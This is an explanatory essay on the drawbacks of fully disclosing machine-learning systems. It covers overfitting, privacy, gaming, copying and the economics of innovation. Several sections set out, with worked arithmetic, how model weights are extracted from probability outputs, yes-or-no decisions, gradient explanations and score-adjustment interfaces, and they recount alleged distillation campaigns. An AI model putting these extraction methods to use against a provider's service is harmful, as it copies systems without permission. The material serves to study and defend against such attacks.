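# The costs of full transparency in machine learning: copying, loss of privacy and overfitting to published cases

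## What full transparency would disclose, and to whom

Machine learning is a family of methods for making computer programs from examples. To build a program that sorts tax returns or ranks job applicants, developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a training procedure derives the rules from those cases. Banks, insurers, tax offices and police forces use such programs to make decisions about people, often without telling them how. The most thorough remedy is full transparency, in which the organisation would disclose all of the system's data, its model and its tests to the public. That would make mistakes and prejudice easier to find, but it would also have drawbacks for the firms that build the systems, the people whose records were used to build them, and everyone who needs the decisions to be right.

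### A model that screens loan applications

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, debts and recent missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the bank's training data, the examples from which it makes a model. The model can be very simple. Say that it gives every applicant a score:

score = 40 + 1 × (income in thousands of euros) − 2 × (debts in thousands of euros) − 8 × (missed payments in the past year)

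The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of €36,000, debts of €10,000 and one missed payment scores 40 + 36 − 20 − 8 = 48, so the bank turns her down. The numbers 40, 1, −2 and −8 are the weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs. The training procedure set them, rather than anyone at the bank. It started from arbitrary weights, compared the decisions they produced with what the borrowers did, and adjusted the weights a little at a time to make fewer mistakes. The models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights instead of four, and nobody can read the reason for an output from them as one can here.

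The bank wants to predict whether new applicants will repay, so its developers need to test the model on loans that played no part in training. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) describes the common method of training on 80% of the examples and keeping the other 20% as a test set. Suppose the model with four weights gets 12% of the 8,000 training loans wrong and 13% of the 2,000 test loans. The bank then adds a weight for every postcode. Some postcodes have only one past borrower. If that borrower defaulted, the training procedure can remove a mistake by giving the postcode a weight of −60, after which the bank will refuse nearly everyone who lives there. A few hundred such adjustments might cut the error on the training loans to 4% but raise the error on the test loans to 18%, widening the gap from one percentage point to fourteen. This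 is called overfitting, which means doing better on the cases used to build or choose a model than on new cases of the same kind.

The test set should not be used to choose between models. If the bank trains twenty models and keeps the one with the lowest error on the test set, that model's low error is probably due in part to luck with those 2,000 loans. De Laat therefore recommends a three-way split when there are several candidates: a training set to build the models, a validation set to choose between them, and a test set to measure the one chosen. That measurement is reliable only if the developers have not adjusted anything to fit the test set, which is harder to ensure once everybody has a copy.

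### What there is to disclose

A demand that the bank "open up its algorithm" could refer to at least six things: the training data, the code that cleaned the records and trained the model, the weights, the test cases, the reasons for single decisions, or the error rates. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, count most of these under transparency and distinguish it from explainability, which is an account of how a system gets from a given input to a given output. Developers often confuse the two. Publishing the weights might still leave the applicant without a reason, and the bank could give her one without publishing them. For example, it could offer a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For the applicant with 48 points, the bank could say that €1,000 less debt would have been enough.

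An overall error rate can also mislead. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everybody is 95% accurate but useless to the bank. A useful disclosure would count separately the good borrowers the bank refused and the bad ones it accepted, and would give both figures by sex or ethnic group as well as overall.

*Transparent Predictions* (Zarsky, 2013), a law article about governments that use data mining to pick out tax cheats and other offenders, distinguishes disclosures by stage and by recipient. Danaher (2014), in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, illustrates the stages with the US tax service: officials decide which financial details to collect, a program analyses them to predict who is understating income, and staff use the predictions to choose whom to audit. Officials could disclose any one of these stages and keep the others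 secret. De Laat, who adopts both distinctions, lists oversight bodies, the individuals affected, and the general public as recipients. Competitors are not on the list, but they can read whatever the public can read.

Zarsky tried to match each reason for transparency to the stage at which disclosure would serve it. De Laat calls this futile for machine learning, because nobody can judge a model without knowing how its makers built it, or judge how they built it without knowing the data. This seems right for someone looking for bias, who would need the data to find out whether a weight of −60 on a postcode might reflect many defaults or a single one. It seems less right for the applicant with 48 points, who can learn why the bank refused her without reading 10,000 other people's loan records.

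The table below shows what each recipient could do with each item in the bank's case. It has no column for the public because the public includes all three recipients.

| Item | Decision subject (the applicant) | Competitor | Oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reads other borrowers' records, and her own if she is among them | Gets examples it did not pay to collect | Looks for skewed or mistaken records |
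| Code | Little, without expert help | Saves development work | Repeats the training and compares the result |
| Weights | Works out her score before applying | Runs the same model | Tries the model on applicants of its own invention |
| Test cases | Little | Tunes its own model to them | Repeats the bank's test |
| Reasons for single decisions | Corrects a mistake or contests the refusal | Picks up hints about the rule | Follows up complaints |
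| Error rates | Sees how often the bank misjudges people like her | Compares its own model | Spots groups with many wrongful refusals |

### The case for openness

Most people who want more disclosure start with the person affected by a decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the federation of Europe's consumer organisations, argues that consumers who cannot see how a decision was made cannot tell whether it was justified, detect an error or discrimination, or challenge the outcome. BEUC relies on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit too poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its own summary of the judgment,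 *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The EU's AI Act contains a similar right. People whom certain high-risk systems seriously affect can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use.

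Bias is harder to find than an error in one file because it may lie in how the data were collected. New America's *Follow the Data! Algorithmic Transparency Starts with Data Transparency* gives the example of predictive policing. If the arrest records behind a model reflect years of heavier policing in poor and mainly African-American neighbourhoods, the model will send the police back there. To discover why, one has to know the conditions under which the police collected the records, and reading the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient. De Laat adds that the people who labelled the examples may have been prejudiced, or that the records of one group may be fewer, less detailed and less accurate than those of another.

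Openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims, which matters because a test set can miss faults. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, describes an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies on its test set. An explanation method, which marked the parts of each picture that mattered most to the output, showed that the classifier might be relying on snow in the background. The test pictures, like the training pictures, presumably showed wolves in snow, so the test score could not have revealed the fault.

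Disclosure might also let outsiders improve the system. In a second instalment on the site of the IEET, a think tank, Danaher reconstructs Zarsky's crowdsourcing argument, which is that if an agency posts the details of its model, outside experts will make it more accurate because they are more numerous and more varied than its own staff. Danaher worries that this works only when everybody shares the agency's goal, and many people would rather not pay their taxes. He also doubts Zarsky's argument that officials who must show their work will act more fairly for fear of shame and lost votes. Few citizens can judge the analytical stage of a model, and the programmers responsible for it do not stand for election. A journalist or consumer group with one competent analyst might be enough to judge it on the public's behalf, but somebody would have to pay the analyst.

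None of this is yet a case for full transparency. BEUC wants explanations for the people affected, but does not ask the bank to publish its customers' records online. De Laat starts from full disclosure to everyone, because it would give people the information they need to hold an organisation to account, but he concludes that only oversight bodies should see everything.

### Who benefits from an explanation

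Weller examines the question of audience further than the others, distinguishing eight types of transparency by who receives the information and why. A developer wants to debug the system. A user wants to know roughly what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances, society wants to become comfortable with its strengths and limits, and someone refused credit wants to check that decision. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants a detailed trail to follow after something like a car crash, and a sixth type provides information for safety monitoring. Weller thinks these six are broadly good for society, provided the explanations are faithful, meaning they convey a true understanding and hide nothing important.

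In his two remaining types, the audience and the beneficiary are different. A company may explain a decision so that the user feels comfortable and stays, or explain a recommendation so that the user clicks and buys. Weller illustrates the danger with a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they simply asked, 60% of people let them in. When they added that they were in a rush, 94% did. When they added only that they had to make copies, which gave no reason to let them go first, 93% did. The favour was small, and a person refused a mortgage may be less easily satisfied. Still, a bank that writes "because you did not meet our lending criteria" is trying something similar. A bank can also serve its own ends with a faithful explanation, by choosing it from many faithful ones.

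Giving everyone honest information can leave them all worse off. Weller shows this with a version of Braess's paradox, from the study of road traffic. Suppose six drivers must get from S to T, by way of either U or V. The delay in minutes on the roads S–U and V–T is 10 times the number of cars on them, and on S–V and U–T it is 50 plus the number of cars. The drivers settle at three on each route, and each takes 10 × 3 + (50 + 3) = 83 minutes. Now everybody learns of a road from U to V that was there all along, with a delay of 10 plus the number of cars. The first driver to switch to S–U–V–T takes only 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, so others switch too. But this puts more cars on S–U and V–T, and the switching stops only when two drivers are on each of the three possible routes. Each driver then takes 10 × 4 + (50 + 2) = 92 minutes, nine more than before they learned of the road.

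Weller shows that, with slightly different delays, telling only a small group about the road makes all the drivers better off, especially those in the group, while telling everybody makes all of them worse off. The example proves that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. But the mechanism is general. Each person uses the information for their own ends, and part of the resulting harm falls on others.

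Weller finds a different harm in the economist Andrea Prat's work on fund managers. American pension funds did worse in the stock market than mutual funds, although pension clients hear a lot about their managers' strategies and mutual fund investors typically see only the returns. Prat's explanation is that managers whose clients watch what they do will ignore their own hunches and do what a competent manager is expected to do. Information about results does not have this effect. If the explanation carries over to machine learning, publishing a bank's error rates is safer than publishing every choice its developers made, though software teams may not behave like fund managers. Weller also warns against treating openness as a goal rather than a means. If a driverless car passes stringent safety tests and almost never crashes, he thinks it may make sense to allow it on the road before anyone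 fully understands how it works.

### Four costs

De Laat found four objections to full transparency in the literature. Three are harms: people in the data lose their privacy, people subject to the model game it, and companies lose their competitive edge. The fourth is that even experts may not understand the disclosed model, which would limit the benefit of disclosure but do no damage in itself. Overfitting to published test cases is another harm, which he does not list. The risk that people will misuse a model's dangerous capabilities is a separate argument against releasing weights.

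Copying and exposure arise from what recipients learn. A rival that downloads the bank's weights has the bank's product without having paid for the 10,000 loans, some of them bad, used to build it. A neighbour who recognises a borrower in the training data from a postcode and an income learns that the borrower defaulted. If the bank takes the files down the next day, the rival still has its copy and the neighbour still knows about the default.

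Gaming and overfitting arise from how recipients use the disclosed information. An applicant with 48 points who sees the scoring rule might move €1,000 of debt into a relative's name for a week. She would then score 50 but be no likelier to repay. The training procedure derived the weight of −2 from borrowers who had never seen the rule, so the weight predicts repayment less well once applicants react this way. Developers who can see the test cases may likewise adjust their models until the published error rate falls, without improving predictions for new applicants. The bank can respond to some extent by retraining on loans made after publication or collecting fresh test cases, but it will have to keep doing so for as long as it keeps publishing.

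## How disclosure lets competitors copy a model

Publishing the bank's weights would save a rival the most work, followed by publishing the training data and code. With the data and code, the rival would have to train the model itself, which costs almost nothing for a model with four weights and a great deal for a chatbot. But it would also know how to fix the model and build the next version, so for a small model the data may be worth more than the weights. Detailed outputs, such as the exact probability that an applicant will repay, reveal less because the rival has to infer the model from many of them, and yes-or-no answers reveal the least.

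Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use them with little further work. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports on a congressional investigation of three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, that run open-weight models from China for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The Chinese developers chose to publish those weights. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and offer the model through a website or a programming interface, but a rival can still learn a good deal from the model's answers.

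### Working backwards from the answers

Reconstructing a model from its answers to queries, known as model extraction, takes only school algebra when the model is simple. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring rule with a logistic model, which gives the probability that an applicant will repay. The model uses two features, income and debts, both in thousands of euros. It first computes

z = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debts

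and then turns z into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The bank's website shows p to anyone who fills in a form. A rival who guesses that the model is logistic does not know the three numbers in the formula for z, but can undo the last step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). This quantity is called the log-odds. It is the logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, and it changes in a straight line with income and with debts. The rival fills in the form three times.

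| Income | Debts | Probability shown | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.731059 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.880797 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.500000 | 0 |

Raising income from 40 to 60 adds 1 to the log-odds, so the weight on income is 1/20, or 0.05. Raising debts from 0 to 10 subtracts 1, so the weight on debts is −0.10. The constant must then be 1 − 40 × 0.05 = −1, which gives the rival the whole model.

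A logistic model with d features has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to copy it, provided that none of them repeats what the others reveal. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on logistic models they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. At Google's prices of the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. They sometimes had to work out how Amazon recoded the inputs as well, and the most expensive attack took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not training examples, so a bank that paid for 10,000 loans is no safer from copying than one that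 paid for 100.

The obvious defence is to show less, for example by rounding probabilities to whole percentages. The rival would then see 73% and 88% for the two applicants without debts. The true values could be from 72.5% to 73.5% and from 87.5% to 88.5%, which puts the weight on income between 0.046 and 0.054. More queries would narrow the range. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect their attack on a more general kind of logistic model. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only the final decisions.

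Withholding the probabilities altogether increases the number of queries the rival needs by much more, because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information. Suppose the bank lends whenever p is at least 0.5. The rival can set the debts to zero and search for the income at which the answer changes, halving the range with each query. If the range starts at €0 to €100,000, ten queries locate the boundary to within about €100. A second search with debts of €10,000 gives another point, and because the boundary is a straight line, two points determine it. The rival has used twenty queries instead of three and learned less. It knows whom the bank would accept, but not how likely the bank thinks each applicant is to repay, because doubling all three numbers in the formula would change the probabilities without changing any decision.

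In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, attacks on simple logistic models that used decisions alone needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as when the model also returned probabilities. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries per model produced a copy that agreed with the original on about 99% of test cases, and the researchers were unsure whether making that many queries would be cheaper than paying for honest use. Returning only decisions also tells applicants less, since someone with a probability of 0.49 gets the same "no" as someone with 0.05.

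### Explanations give away more than answers

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant who scored 48 under its original rule, telling her that each extra €1,000 of income would add 1 point to her score, each €1,000 of debt takes off 2, and each missed payment takes off 8. The letter is helpful to her, but it also reveals three of the model's four weights. Anyone who knows that she earns €36,000, owes €10,000 and has missed one payment can work out the fourth, since 48 − 36 + 20 + 8 = 40. A rival with this information could copy the whole model without the four queries needed to work it out from scores alone.

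Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They considered explanations that give the gradient, a list of how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Many tools that highlight the important parts of a picture start from the gradient. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals them all.

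A neural network with one hidden layer takes more work to copy. In the networks studied, each hidden unit outputs zero until its combined input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. The thresholds divide the possible inputs into regions, and the gradient is the same throughout each region. The attacker moves along a line of inputs until the gradient jumps, which happens when a unit switches on or off. The difference between the gradients on either side of the jump gives that unit's weights, except for their sign. A final round of queries determines the sign. With h hidden units and d inputs, the attack takes on the order of h log h queries. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d × h, because the network has about that many weights and each output supplies a single number. In experiments on two standard collections of small images, a cruder method that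 fits a new model to the gradients also needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than one that fits it to the outputs.

The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and a bank can explain a refusal without giving a gradient. It can give a counterfactual explanation instead, which reveals less. If the bank tells an applicant that €1,000 less debt would have been enough for approval, it gives her a point exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval, which a rival would otherwise need about ten yes-or-no queries to find. Three such letters to different applicants will usually determine the whole boundary if the model has three features, but a model with three hundred features would require about three hundred letters, and the rival would have to find that many refused applicants willing to share them. For most models, a right to an explanation for the person affected therefore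 reveals much less than a public service that explains any input on request.

### What researchers recovered from commercial language models

Given a piece of text, a language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The model's last layer computes these scores by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a matrix of weights. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In versions of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, the list has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

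In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the fact that a model computes its many output scores from far fewer internal numbers. If a model had only two internal numbers, every list of 32,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two lists in varying proportions, so a third list would add nothing new. In a model with 2,048 internal numbers, the lists stop adding anything new after 2,048. An attacker can therefore learn the size of the model's internal representation by sending random prompts and counting how many independent lists come back. Factorising the same lists yields the weights of the last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

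Commercial providers did not show users all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could recover the complete list by raising a few tokens at a time into the visible group. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two of its models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that these layers took in 1,024 and 2,048 internal numbers respectively. Finding the size of two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the sizes and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000 in queries, but did not do so.

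OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. One is to refuse queries that both adjust the scores and request the probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Each of these defenses also restricts honest customers, who use the adjustments to control what the model writes.

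The attack achieved little as a way of copying a product. The researchers recovered one layer, saw no obvious way to reach the others, and could name no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a theoretical study of simpler language models, lists other parts that researchers have extracted, including the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Nobody in this line of work has reconstructed a whole commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their method is more dangerous than distillation, which needs no special access.

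### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival bank could invent 10,000 applicants, run each one through the first bank's model, and train its own model to give the same answers. It could do this without seeing the original weights or making bad loans to learn from. With a language model, the copier sends questions and trains its own model on the replies. The copier can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts, and reward the weaker one for higher grades.

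Distillation is an old technique and usually harmless. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model in violation of the owner's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of training their own models on the outputs of its model Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax, a total of over 16 million, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbade the use. Anthropic said all three wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's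 campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, partly because it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them advanced chips.

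Other American developers made similar complaints in the same month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions. Google reported a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

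In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of a still larger campaign, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the Chinese newspaper Global Times. A later headline in Tom's Hardware gave the size of the campaign as 151 million queries. On September 8, three US security agencies issued an advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At the end of September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

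The companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered Global Times when it published its June article, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the September advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry, however, objected to "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called the allegations groundless, said that distillation is a common and neutral practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. So the two governments disagree about both what happened and whether it would have been wrong.

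How much the copying helped is harder to establish than whether it took place. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that "much" of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Just Security, which wants sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign, and that it probably varies with the ability targeted and the copier's skill in using the data. The number of exchanges doesn't reliably indicate the gain, since a few well-chosen examples may teach a model more than millions of uninformative ones. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in April that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less.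 If he is right, distillation takes customers from the original developers even though the copies are less capable.

### Why some developers hide a model's reasoning

Many current models write out pages of working before they answer, and this working is more useful to a copier than the answer. A student model trained only on the applicant's figures and the score of 48 has to infer the scoring rule, whereas the working, 40 + 36 − 20 − 8 = 48, shows how the score was calculated. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to set out the reasoning behind completed answers step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

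Some developers therefore show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary describes roughly how the model did the task but omits most of the detail that a student model would learn from. This protects the model only partly, because competitors can still copy the answers and learn from a good summary. It also works only for closed models, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it and read everything it writes.

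Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning lose the means to check it. Suppose a lender's chatbot advises against a loan because it has mistaken the applicant's yearly income for ten years' income. The full text would show the mistake, but a summary might say, accurately but unhelpfully, that the model compared her income with her debts. A programmer whose automated assistant has broken something would also struggle to find the step that went wrong, and an auditor who suspects that a model relies on postcodes could not look for them in its reasoning. All three have to trust that the summary leaves out nothing important, although the developer who supplies it has an interest in withholding information. Even the full text would not settle every doubt, since a model may reach an answer for reasons the text does not mention.

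Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. That will be hard for reasoning, because a model can learn an argument from much the same detail that a person needs to follow it.

### What publication would add

How much a developer gives away by publishing a model depends on how easily rivals can already copy it. If a bank shows exact probabilities from a logistic model to anyone who fills in a form, a competent rival can already work out the weights, so publishing them would reveal nothing new. If the bank instead answers only real applicants, checks their identity and tells them only yes or no, a rival would struggle to collect even a few dozen answers, and publication would give away nearly everything.

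The developer of a large language model is closer to the second bank. Distillation copies only the abilities that the copier thinks to ask about, and it takes money, staff and, if Anthropic's figures are right, millions of exchanges. Published weights contain every ability the model has, and a company with no research staff can download them. MiniMax's reported switch to the new Claude model suggests that a distiller also has to start again with each release, whereas compulsory publication would give competitors each release for free.

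A developer can also fight distillation in progress by closing accounts or changing the interface, as OpenAI and Google did after the work of Carlini and colleagues. Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That seems optimistic about abilities a rival has already copied, though it may well be right about future ones. Once the weights are public, the developer has no such defence and also loses any protection under trade-secret law.

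Copying does not always hurt a model's developer. The Chinese developers whose models Airbnb and DoorDash use released their weights for free, and the House Homeland Security Committee regards this as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent on them. A developer who earns money from hosting, support or a later paid version may want as many copies in use as possible. Compulsory publication would do the most harm to developers who make their money by selling access to the model itself. Determining whether they would then invest less requires evidence about innovation, not just about how models are copied.

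### Whether distillation wrongs developers who used others' work

American developers trained their models partly on text they took from the internet, often without asking. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, Elon Musk, whose company builds competing models, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The charge is that a company that trained on other people's writing without permission is hypocritical to object when a rival trains on its model's output.

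Just Security quotes Musk and offers several replies. The distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. Authors who think a developer has infringed their copyright can sue in American courts. The United States also has an interest in keeping these abilities from China's military, whatever American companies may have done.

Only the point about fraud bears on whether distillation wrongs the developer. National security may justify sanctions, but it would do so even if the developers had no claim of their own. The chance to sue gives authors a possible remedy but does not show that they were treated fairly. Fraud is a real difference, since deceiving a seller to obtain a service is wrong whoever owns the result. But it is a narrower complaint than the developers need, because it would not cover a rival who bought access openly and broke only a clause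 against training on the outputs. The same article concedes that the developers' own scraping may often have broken the terms of the websites they took text from. If breaking such terms wrongs a developer, then developers who broke websites' terms wronged those websites too.

A consistent position must hold either that both practices need permission or that neither does, and deceit is wrong in either case. On both views, developers have a weaker claim to exclusive use of their models than talk of theft suggests. But this strengthens the case for compulsory publication only against companies that built their models from other people's work. It doesn't apply to the bank, which made its own loans and bore the losses on the bad ones.

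## Whether mandatory disclosure slows innovation

When a rival copies a bank's model, the bank loses money, but borrowers may get cheaper loans. The public is worse off if banks stop building useful models because they expect rivals to copy them. The economic case for secrecy therefore depends on whether the prospect of copying deters firms from starting projects, and it could hold even for a developer with no moral claim to its model.

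### How long a lead a project needs

Suppose a better model would cost the bank €100,000 to build and earn an extra €10,000 a month until a rival copied it, and nothing after that. The bank would need a lead of 10 months to break even. If it expected a lead of 14 months, it would expect a profit of €40,000 and build the model. A disclosure rule that cut the lead to 8 months would turn this profit into a loss of €20,000, so the bank would drop the project. If the lead were instead 30 months and the rule cut it to 20, the profit would fall from €200,000 to €100,000, but the bank would still build the model.

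A firm can therefore be right that disclosure would cost it a lot of money and still build as much as before. Disclosure costs the second project more than the first, but only the first stops. The effect on innovation depends on how many projects are close to the ten-month threshold, and firms' complaints about lost profits don't show how many there are.

The example depends heavily on earnings falling to nothing on the day the copy appears. If customers are slow to move and the bank still earns €2,000 a month for another year, the project with the 8-month lead brings in €104,000 and goes ahead. The risk of failure, by contrast, makes fewer projects worthwhile. If half of all such projects fail, each success has to earn €200,000 to cover the failures, so the bank needs a lead of 20 months. The project whose lead fell from 30 months to 20 would then only break even. The example also assumes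 that the rule shortens the lead, but a bank that shows exact probabilities to anyone who fills in a form would have little lead even without the rule.

### What rivals do with what they learn

Disclosure can also make projects cheaper. Suppose five banks each plan to spend €100,000 testing whether rent payment records help predict repayment. If the first to finish publishes its results, the other four can save up to €400,000 between them, or spend the money on a question nobody has answered. One of them may improve on the published model, which economists call follow-on innovation. If every bank must disclose, the first bank can read about that improvement. If other banks' disclosures cut the cost of its next model from €100,000 to €75,000, a lead of 8 months would be enough.

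However, a bank that can read its rivals' work for free may wait for one of them to do the research first. If all five banks wait, nobody learns anything about rent payments. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### Whether developers need secrecy to recover their costs

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the case for secrecy as a way to protect innovation is often particularly weak for systems that make decisions about people. They believe trade secrecy benefits society only where disclosure would let others copy developers' work and so prevent developers from recovering their investment.

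Government is Cofone and Strandburg's clearest example. When a tax office builds its own model, taxpayers pay for it and there is no market in which to recover the cost. When the office commissions a model from a company, the company can include the development cost in its price. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a vendor selling a ready-made product to many public bodies may have a legitimate concern. This exception could be large. Suppose a vendor spends €100,000 on a model that it hopes to sell to five cities for €25,000 each. If the first city insists on publication, the other four can use the model for free, so the vendor will build it only if the first city is willing to pay at least €100,000, four times the planned price.

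Outside government, Cofone and Strandburg point to first-mover advantages, patents, copyright and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Because of these, the bank can expect some earnings even after a rival has copied its model. They say only that these advantages may be sufficient, and whether they are will vary between products. A borrower with a ten-year mortgage is unlikely to leave because another bank has the same scoring model, while a programmer can switch to a cheaper chatbot in an afternoon.

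Their most interesting argument is about how long secrets last. Trade-secret law lets competitors take a product apart to see how it works, or invent the same thing independently. For most industrial products, they suggest, the time this takes roughly matches the investment in the product, so the inventor gets about as long a lead as it needs. A bank's model can escape this limit because its outputs are separate decisions sent to thousands of people, and only the bank finds out who repaid. The bank may also be the only holder of the data, which it collected through lending. It could then have a lead of many years on a model that was cheap to make.

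This applies to a bank that answers only real applicants, and only with yes or no, but not to a developer that sells access to anyone, because rivals can then use model extraction or distillation. Data is also not always a cheap by-product. When a bank lends to people its rivals refuse, partly to learn which of them repay, the defaults are part of the cost of that data.

Even where the argument holds, it does not justify immediate publication. If the bank has a lead of 120 months and needs ten months, it can publish after two years, but publishing on the first day might leave it with less than ten months. Cofone and Strandburg themselves favour disclosure in stages, or other ways to pay for innovation.

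Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that secrecy can weaken the incentive to make models more accurate. A city that buys a system to predict which families need help may never learn how often the system was wrong. If buyers cannot tell a good model from a bad one, a vendor has more reason to spend money on sales than on accuracy. Publishing error rates would help correct this and would reveal little that a competitor could copy.

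### Evidence from patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, in return for a description that would let others make it. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required it to publish most new applications after 18 months. Before the law passed, 26 Nobel laureates argued in a letter to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle invention.

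Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested the effect of earlier publication using 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003. Each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which already published applications after 18 months. Comparing twins before and after the American change separates its effect from the quality of the invention. The researchers found that after the change, later patents cited the American applications 14.7% more over ten years, and the citations arrived at least 25% sooner. Very similar inventions also overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that firms were duplicating less of each other's work.

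Spending on research and development rose too. The law brought publication forward the most for firms in fields where the patent office was slow. Firms raised this spending by 4% for each additional 16 months or so that the law brought forward publication of their patents. On average, it brought publication forward by about two years in this version of the study and about a year and a half in Hegde and colleagues' 2023 version. The laureates' fear about the flow of inventions seems to have been wrong, at least for this law.

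Other studies also find that people build on what they can read. Before the internet, inventors could consult patents at special libraries. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, found that patenting near a new library rose by 8–20% relative to similar regions, and that inventors took up more ideas from elsewhere. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others about poor descriptions, and applicants do not choose their examiner. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*, used this variation and found that patents from lenient examiners led to significantly less follow-on innovation.

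After the 1999 law, firms innovated more when their rivals revealed more, but firms whose own applications reached competitors innovated less. Cofone and Strandburg count this as evidence for disclosure, because follow-on innovation rose despite the losses to the firms that disclosed.

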